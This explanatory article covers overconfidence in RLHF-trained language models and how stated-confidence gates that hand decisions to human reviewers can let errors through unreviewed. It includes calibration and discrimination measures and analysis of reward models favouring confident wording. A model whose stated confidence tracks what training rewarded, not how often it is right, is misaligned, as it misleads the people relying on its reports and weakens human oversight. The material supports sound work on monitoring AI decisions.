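# Overconfidence in RLHF-trained language models and the use of stated confidence to escalate decisions to humans

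## What a model's confidence is and how it is checked

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training, and organizations use them to make or propose decisions, such as whether an expense claim follows the rules or whether a scan shows a tumor. Having a person check every decision would use up much of the time the model saves, so organizations often ask the model how sure it is and have people review only the doubtful cases.

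Suppose a model reads an expense claim and answers, with a stated confidence of 92%, that it complies with company policy. The software around the model accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more, so the company pays the claim without human review. If the model had stated 85%, the software would have escalated the claim, which means handing the decision to a person. A rule like this is a confidence gate, and 90% is its threshold.

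Such a gate can fail because the model is overconfident, for example when it states 92% confidence on a batch of answers and only 75% of them are right. It can also fail because the stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so that both get the same 92%. These problems need different measurements, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged, though people often treat them as one problem.

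### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and so continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

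The further training is called post-training, and its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to prompts. It then trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate these responses on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses the contractors would probably prefer. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and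 an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers now usually penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and in production they keep updating the preference data and reward models instead of making a single pass. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits subjects where a program can mark an answer right or wrong, such as mathematics and coding.

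Base training compares each predicted word with real text. RLHF rates whole responses by what one group of people liked. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values at large. None of these steps compares the probabilities a model writes down with how often it is right.

### Token probabilities, numbers and words

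The word "confidence" covers several different things. One of them exists whether or not anybody asks for it. A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each token given the ones before. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which in this case gives about 0.85. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that researchers must make such decisions even for multiple-choice questions, for instance about which tokens count as the answer, and that these decisions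 change the measured confidence. Token probabilities also apply to a particular wording, so a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" without any doubt about the city.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt, which asks for the letter of an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. They counted refusals and unreadable replies as random answers with 25% confidence, because dropping them would have favored the models that refuse most often on hard questions.

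A model may also express confidence in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this is probably the 1987 edition", as it mostly does in ordinary chat. A gate cannot compare a phrase with a threshold until someone assigns the phrase a number, so most gates prompt the model for a number directly.

When a model says it is 92% confident, it generates that number as text, the same way it generates the rest of its reply. It does this after writing the answer, and nothing forces the number to match the answer's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Users often can't choose between the two measures, because companies that sell access to the strongest models often do not expose token probabilities, while anyone can ask any model to state its confidence.

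### Calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right, and likewise at every other level. If $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means $\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C$. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single wrong answer given with 70% confidence is not evidence of bad calibration.

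The simplest check is to subtract. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 or 0, then

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

is average confidence minus accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call it the calibration gap. A positive gap is overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. But errors in opposite directions cancel: a model that is too sure on hard questions and too modest on easy ones can come out at zero.

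Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual remedy and the most widely used measure in this literature. It sorts answers into groups ("bins") by their confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, takes the gap in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means the stated numbers miss the actual success rate by ten percentage points on average.

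The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in the 90–100% bin have 91% confidence and are all correct, while the other half have 99% confidence and are correct 90% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 95%, so the bin shows no gap, even though each half is off by nine points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can understate the true error but never overstate it. When they tested an image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

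When data are scarce, narrow bins have the opposite problem and overstate calibration error. If every answer has its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence in each answer shows a gap of 0.2 on each right answer and 0.8 on each wrong one, for an ECE of 0.32. This kind of noise explains why the usual binned estimate in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) was most biased for models with no calibration error. The number of bins can also affect comparisons between models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), moving from 2,000 bins to 5 reversed the trend in the standard measure.

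No estimator removes the problem entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. It shows that if a model's probabilities fill some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there are data on which its average result is off by at least 0.125, however large the sample. The theorem matters less for stated confidence because it concerns numbers that vary continuously, whereas language models tend to reuse a few round figures, and an evaluator can treat each figure as its own bin. An ECE reported without its binning is still hard to interpret, and small differences between two published values deserve little weight.

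The Brier score avoids bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 92% adds 0.0064 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.8464, so confident mistakes raise the score most, and lower scores are better. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 70%. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, even when a model is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model that guesses among four options and reports 25% each time scores 0.1875, the baseline in *Confidence Bench*. One that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% scores 0.16.

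Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration results, although each included results on dozens of benchmarks. Anyone who wants to use such a model's confidence to decide what to escalate therefore has to measure its calibration first.

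### Discrimination

A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to escalate, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A threshold of 75% would accept every answer, a threshold of 85% would escalate every answer, and no threshold would escalate only some of them.

What this model lacks is discrimination, the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

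$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence on the right answer and $p^{-}$ is the confidence on the wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The value depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size.

Two hypothetical models, each right on 80% of its answers, show how much the measures can differ. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones.

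| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 98.2% |
| ECE, one bin per stated figure | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors caught when people review one answer in five | 20%, by luck | 100% |

Model B is badly overconfident, and both ECE and the Brier score rank it below Model A. For a gate it is perfect: set the threshold at 97% and every mistake goes to a person. (With ten equal-width bins its ECE would be 0.182, since both of its figures land in the top bin.)

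The Brier score is misleading here because it combines the two properties. Allan Murphy's standard decomposition expresses it as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is squared calibration error. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on accuracy. Both models have an uncertainty of 0.16. Model A has zero calibration error and zero resolution. Model B has the maximum resolution, 0.16, but its reliability term is larger, at 0.181.

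Real systems show the same split in milder form. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with a signal from the model's internal state and a consensus measure taken from its behavior. Contrary to a prediction made in advance, ECE did not separate the three. The values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, a spread too small to distinguish from zero, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Each signal's ECE was computed on a different set of questions, so the comparison is only approximate, but an evaluator using ECE alone would have had no reason to prefer one signal to another.

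Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tracked an open model, Qwen3-8B, through training that penalized inaccurate confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often until stated confidence matched accuracy on average, without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

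Specialists disagree about whether calibration or ranking, as measured by AUROC, matters more in use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful for deployment than calibration. Their view is fair for a person reading one answer, who needs answers given with 92% confidence to be right 92% of the time, but doubtful for a gate that decides which cases to escalate. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested gates on medical images in *Answer or Defer?* and argue that calibration does not show whether a score can pick out the cases to defer, because a miscalibrated score can still rank cases well.

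### What a gate lets through

Letting machines decline to decide is an idea much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines for reading printed characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rule for rejecting and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Researchers now call this the reject option. In the simplest version, the threshold depends only on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

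*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two situations in which a model should decline to make a prediction: when the case is ambiguous given the information the model has, and when it is unlike anything in the training data. The paper also notes that any design that takes its confidence score from the same model that makes the prediction has a weakness, because the quality of its rejections then depends heavily on the quality of that score.

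Two quantities describe what a gate does. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of cases the gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The gate accepts a case when its stated confidence $c$ is at least $\tau$. Let $A(\tau)$ be the number of cases it accepts out of $N$, and $W(\tau)$ the number of accepted cases in which the answer is wrong. As Sabbaghziarani and colleagues define the two quantities, they come to

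$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A(\tau)}{N}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{W(\tau)}{A(\tau)}$$

where $R$ is the selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If confidence discriminates, it should lower the risk too. The best achievable gate for a given error limit is the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping $R$ under the limit. An evaluator who picks that threshold after seeing the results gets a flattering figure, so a fair test chooses it on one set of cases and measures it on another.

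These quantities describe a gate better than AUROC does. AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, including many that no sensible threshold would separate, so a signal with a decent AUROC can still be weak among high-confidence answers, where the gate operates.

In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. The gate accepts every decision with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

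| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more: accepted | 720 | 130 | 850 |
| Below 90%: escalated | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| All decisions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 85%. Selective risk is 15.3% (130 errors in 850 answers), compared with an error rate of 20% without the gate. The model is overconfident, since calibrated answers at 90% confidence or more would have included at most 85 errors instead of 130.

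Studies of gates, such as *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), also report the share of errors that the gate catches for review and the share that escape it. In this example the gate catches 70 of the 200 errors, or 35%, and the other 130 go out without review. Reviewing 150 decisions chosen at random would catch 30 errors on average, or 15%, so using the model's confidence more than doubles the errors found with the same reviewing effort. With a perfect ranking, all 150 reviewed decisions would be errors, and the gate would catch 75%.

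Correcting a model's stated confidence can remove its overconfidence without reducing the number of errors accepted. Suppose the model uses only two figures, 95% for the 850 decisions and 70% for the 150, which gives an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.625. Someone with access to past results then replaces 95% with 84.7% and 70% with 53.3%, the actual success rates. ECE drops to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.625 because the order has not changed. Any threshold between the two new figures accepts the same 850 decisions, with the same 130 errors.

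This holds for every strictly increasing function $g$, meaning any rescaling that preserves the order of confidence values and keeps different values distinct. The condition $c \ge \tau$ is true exactly when $g(c) \ge g(\tau)$, so for every gate on the old numbers there is a gate on the new ones that accepts the same cases. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues conclude that such recalibration, including the common method of temperature scaling, cannot improve the best achievable gate. It can make Model B from the earlier table perfectly calibrated but cannot help Model A.

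Rescaling confidence still affects which decisions a gate escalates if its threshold stays fixed. If the company in the example corrects the numbers but leaves the threshold at 90%, all 1,000 decisions go to a person. A threshold derived from costs, like Chow's, also makes sense only if decisions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration helps to set the right threshold, while discrimination limits how well any threshold can separate right decisions from wrong ones.

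Raising the threshold would not fix this gate either, because 850 decisions are tied at 95% and any higher setting would escalate all of them. Such ties are common in practice. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that most of their models gave hundreds of images the same confidence value, such as 90%.

Reviewers are also badly placed to notice the gate's failures, because they see only the 150 escalated decisions. Nearly half of those are wrong, so reviewers may reasonably conclude that the model's stated confidence picks out the decisions that need review. The other 130 errors are among the accepted decisions, which nobody reviews. To estimate their number, the company has to check a sample of accepted decisions by hand, including some with 95% stated confidence.

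## GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes two plots comparing the calibration of the GPT-4 base model with that of GPT-4 after post-training. The plots appear in a passage on the model's limitations, and researchers still cite them as evidence that post-training harms calibration.

### The two plots

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, the model assigns a token probability to each of the letters A to D. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the points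 lie clearly off the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.074.

The base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI used, so post-training mainly made the model's probabilities less reliable, rather than its answers.

The plots include all four options for each question, not only the one the model would pick. If the four probabilities add up to 1, they average 25%, and exactly a quarter of the options are right, so average confidence minus accuracy is zero for any model. In such a plot, an overconfident model has high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are too low. A gate depends mostly on the high probabilities, because those are the answers it accepts. The caption gives neither the number of questions nor the number of bins, so the change in the shape of the curve is better evidence than the exact ratio between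 the two ECE values.

The plots concern the token probabilities of single answer letters, not stated confidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which reprints the plots, notes that a multiple-choice test does not measure the calibration of text that a model generates freely.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from RLHF. The second plot is labeled "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints both plots as "before" and "after" reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning and extra rewards from GPT-4 classifiers, which checked whether the model refused the right requests. The report has no plot from between these steps.

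Some models are much more overconfident than others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

### An earlier model and a simple repair

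Eight months before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported the same loss of calibration in one of their own models and largely corrected it by adjusting the temperature. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

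As a quick side experiment they tested a model that had gone through RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. The team then changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads its probability. A model computes a score $z_y$, called a logit, for each option $y$, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

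At $T = 1$ this gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even and a lower one makes them more extreme, but the option with the highest score remains the most probable. With two options, raising $T$ from 1 to 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86%. Temperature scaling means choosing $T$ so that the probabilities fit a set of questions with known answers.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of $T = 2.5$ largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. The fact that one value worked for all three suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's probabilities fairly uniformly and that the information in them had survived. The researchers were not surprised by the miscalibration, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also warned that more intensive training might distort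 the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Base training favors calibration because of the loss it minimizes. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some group of similar contexts the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and that the model gives A the probability $p$. Its average loss is

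$$L(p) = -0.7\,\log p - 0.3\,\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency. The loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.91 at $p = 0.945$.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to whole answers. If the answers to which a model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that base training finds such adjustments whenever they are easy for the model to learn. The argument covers questions that resemble the training text. On questions about common misconceptions, the most frequent answer in the text may be wrong, and a model that matches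 the text will then be miscalibrated.

Reinforcement learning has a different objective. The usual version maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the copy made before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. For a single question, the objective is

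$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the trained model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ the reward. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and maximizing $J$ under that condition gives $r(y) - \beta \log\left[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right] = \text{constant}$ for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

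$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, training reweights each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, the reward for A is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The odds of A start at $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$, which gives 17.2, or a probability of about 0.945. If A is still right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by about 24 percentage points. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves the model in this direction.

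The reward does not have to be biased for this to happen. Suppose it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model has no way to tell which 70% of these questions have the answer A. Answering A then earns 0.7 on average and answering B earns 0.3. With the same $\beta$, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.84. Always answering A would earn the most, and only the KL penalty keeps the probability below 1. After such training, the probability of an answer reflects how well it pays to give it, which is a different quantity from how likely it is to be true. (Reward models that favor confident wording add to the problem by a separate route.)

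### When a temperature can undo the damage

The sharpening is the same as a lower temperature if the reward is proportional to the log-probability that the reference model already gave the answer. With $r(y) = c\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

and temperature scaling with $T = 1 + c/\beta$ restores the reference probabilities exactly. The value of 2.5 that worked for Kadavath and colleagues would correspond to $c/\beta = 1.5$. Real rewards have no reason to follow this rule precisely, but they may come close if raters mostly prefer the answers that the model already considered likely.

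When rewards depart from the rule, a temperature that corrects the model's probability on one question may be wrong for another. In the worked example, $T = 3.36$ brings 0.945 back to 0.70. The table applies the same temperature to other invented questions, again with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Reference probability of A | Answer with the higher reward (by 1) | Probability of A after training | After scaling with T = 3.36 |
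|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | A | 0.985 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | A | 0.900 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | B | 0.240 | 0.42 |

In the first three rows, the scaled probabilities are partly wrong but still in the right order, so a gate could still escalate the right questions. The last row is worse because the trained model now answers B with a probability of 0.76, although B is right only 30% of the time. Changing the temperature can't reverse this, because it never changes which option is most probable. Rewards that differ between questions for reasons unrelated to the truth therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration.

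Temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence when there are more than two options, so the rule that rescaling leaves a gate unchanged is only approximately true here. Suppose one question has two plausible options, with logits 2 and 0, and another has four, with logits 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95. At $T = 2.5$ these become 0.69 and 0.62, so the second question now has the lower confidence.

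Tests on newer models suggest that much of the damage can be repaired. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature per model using MMLU questions with known answers. ECE fell from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B. ECE is an average, though, and in Gemma's worst bin confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 points.

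Luo and colleagues also compared post-trained models with their base versions layer by layer. When both versions chose the same answer, their internal predictions stayed similar across the layers, but the post-trained model ended up giving that answer a higher probability. The team calls this confidence drift. When the answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at some intermediate layer, which the team calls process drift. The first three rows of the table look much like confidence drift, and the last row looks much like process drift.

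Temperature scaling did not work as well on GPT-4. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that even after this correction, the model's token-based probabilities remained substantially worse calibrated than its stated confidence.

Another obstacle is that many answers may get the same extreme confidence score. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. The scores could still be used to decide which answers to reject. Recalibration brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks, and rejecting questions whose corrected confidence was below, for example, 90% lowered the error rate among the rest to roughly 10% or less. But any such recalibration gives all answers with a raw confidence of 1.0 the same corrected confidence.

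### Fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning

If the loss function explains the change, supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less than preference training does, because it uses the same loss as base training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with a measure that also works for free-form answers. They asked a model the same question 50 times and had another model group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%, and a model is semantically calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

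Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident.

One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). Like RLHF, DPO trains on human or AI comparisons of answers, but it adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also separates supervised fine-tuning from DPO and PPO, which its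 theoretical analysis finds harmful to calibration, and it uses further supervised fine-tuning to restore calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise shows significant overconfidence in a Llama model after DPO.

The Mistral comparison supports the explanation for GPT-4 only indirectly, because it covers one family of models and uses DPO rather than the PPO-based RLHF that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning may also harm calibration. In a 2023 analysis, Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

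Step-by-step reasoning also disturbs calibration, even in base models. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through mathematics problems this way, the models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of them. The theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model can match its probabilities to its success rate only if it can predict which answers it is likely to give, and on a long problem it usually can't do that before working through the steps.

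### The chat format and the model's own answers

Chat models also differ from base models in their prompts, which use a chat template to mark the user's text and the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only with this template. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the template. It measured the ECE of six open models' token probabilities on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the base model's plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template.

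| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps. The experiment treats post-training as a single step, so it doesn't show which part of post-training raised the ECE.

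The base models were still better calibrated than the post-trained models when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of reading token probabilities, but their calibration was poor. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat template. Both figures are high partly because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that reports high confidence in everything scores very badly. Even so, the near-perfect calibration in OpenAI's first plot doesn't carry over to the percentages a base model writes.

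Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 18.1 points when the model gave a percentage, 26.8 points when it chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high", and 15.8 points when the measure was the token probability of "true" after a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message.

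The effect varied widely between models. On MMLU, it changed stated percentages by 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 points in Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with a difference of 11.2 points in stated percentages. The direction of the effect is surprising because chat models tend to agree with their users. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had good reason to give it.

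The experiment shows that the usual way of asking for confidence, as a follow-up to the model's own reply, produces higher numbers than attributing the same answer to the user. It doesn't quite show that models trust what they have written, because in the multiple-choice tests the researchers inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen. The wording also differed a little, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other.

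Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence without retraining. It is less clear whether this helps a gate, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, and a uniform drop in confidence would not improve the ranking. The drop does not appear to be uniform, however. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared to come from the model.

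## Raters and reward models that prefer confident answers

Reinforcement learning sharpens a model's token probabilities even when the reward is fair. It can also raise stated confidence more directly. Raters read phrases such as "I'm certain" and figures such as "95%" as part of the response, and the reward model scores them. If such wording raises the score, training makes it more common.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

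Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, one that the rater chose ($y_c$) and one that the rater rejected ($y_r$). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for a pair as

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater picks the first response. Truth enters the loss only through the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over a hedged version 53% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the plain version scores higher by $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$.

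Reinforcement learning can turn this small difference into a large one. At the optimum derived in the previous section, training multiplies the odds of the plain version by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 11, so a model that hedged half its answers before training hedges about 8% of them afterward. With $\beta = 0.01$ hedging practically disappears. Leng and colleagues started their training runs with these two values. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a bias too small to notice in an individual rater can still change how often a model hedges.

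Rewarding high numbers can also remove most of the discrimination in a model's stated confidence, even if the reward is the same for right and wrong answers. A hypothetical model states its confidence as either 9 or 6 out of 10. It writes 9 after 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.70. Training then multiplies the odds of writing 9 by 20 for every answer. The model now writes 9 after 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.53. Unlike rescaling, training changes how often the model writes each number, so nearly all its answers end up tied at 9.

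### Certain and doubtful wording

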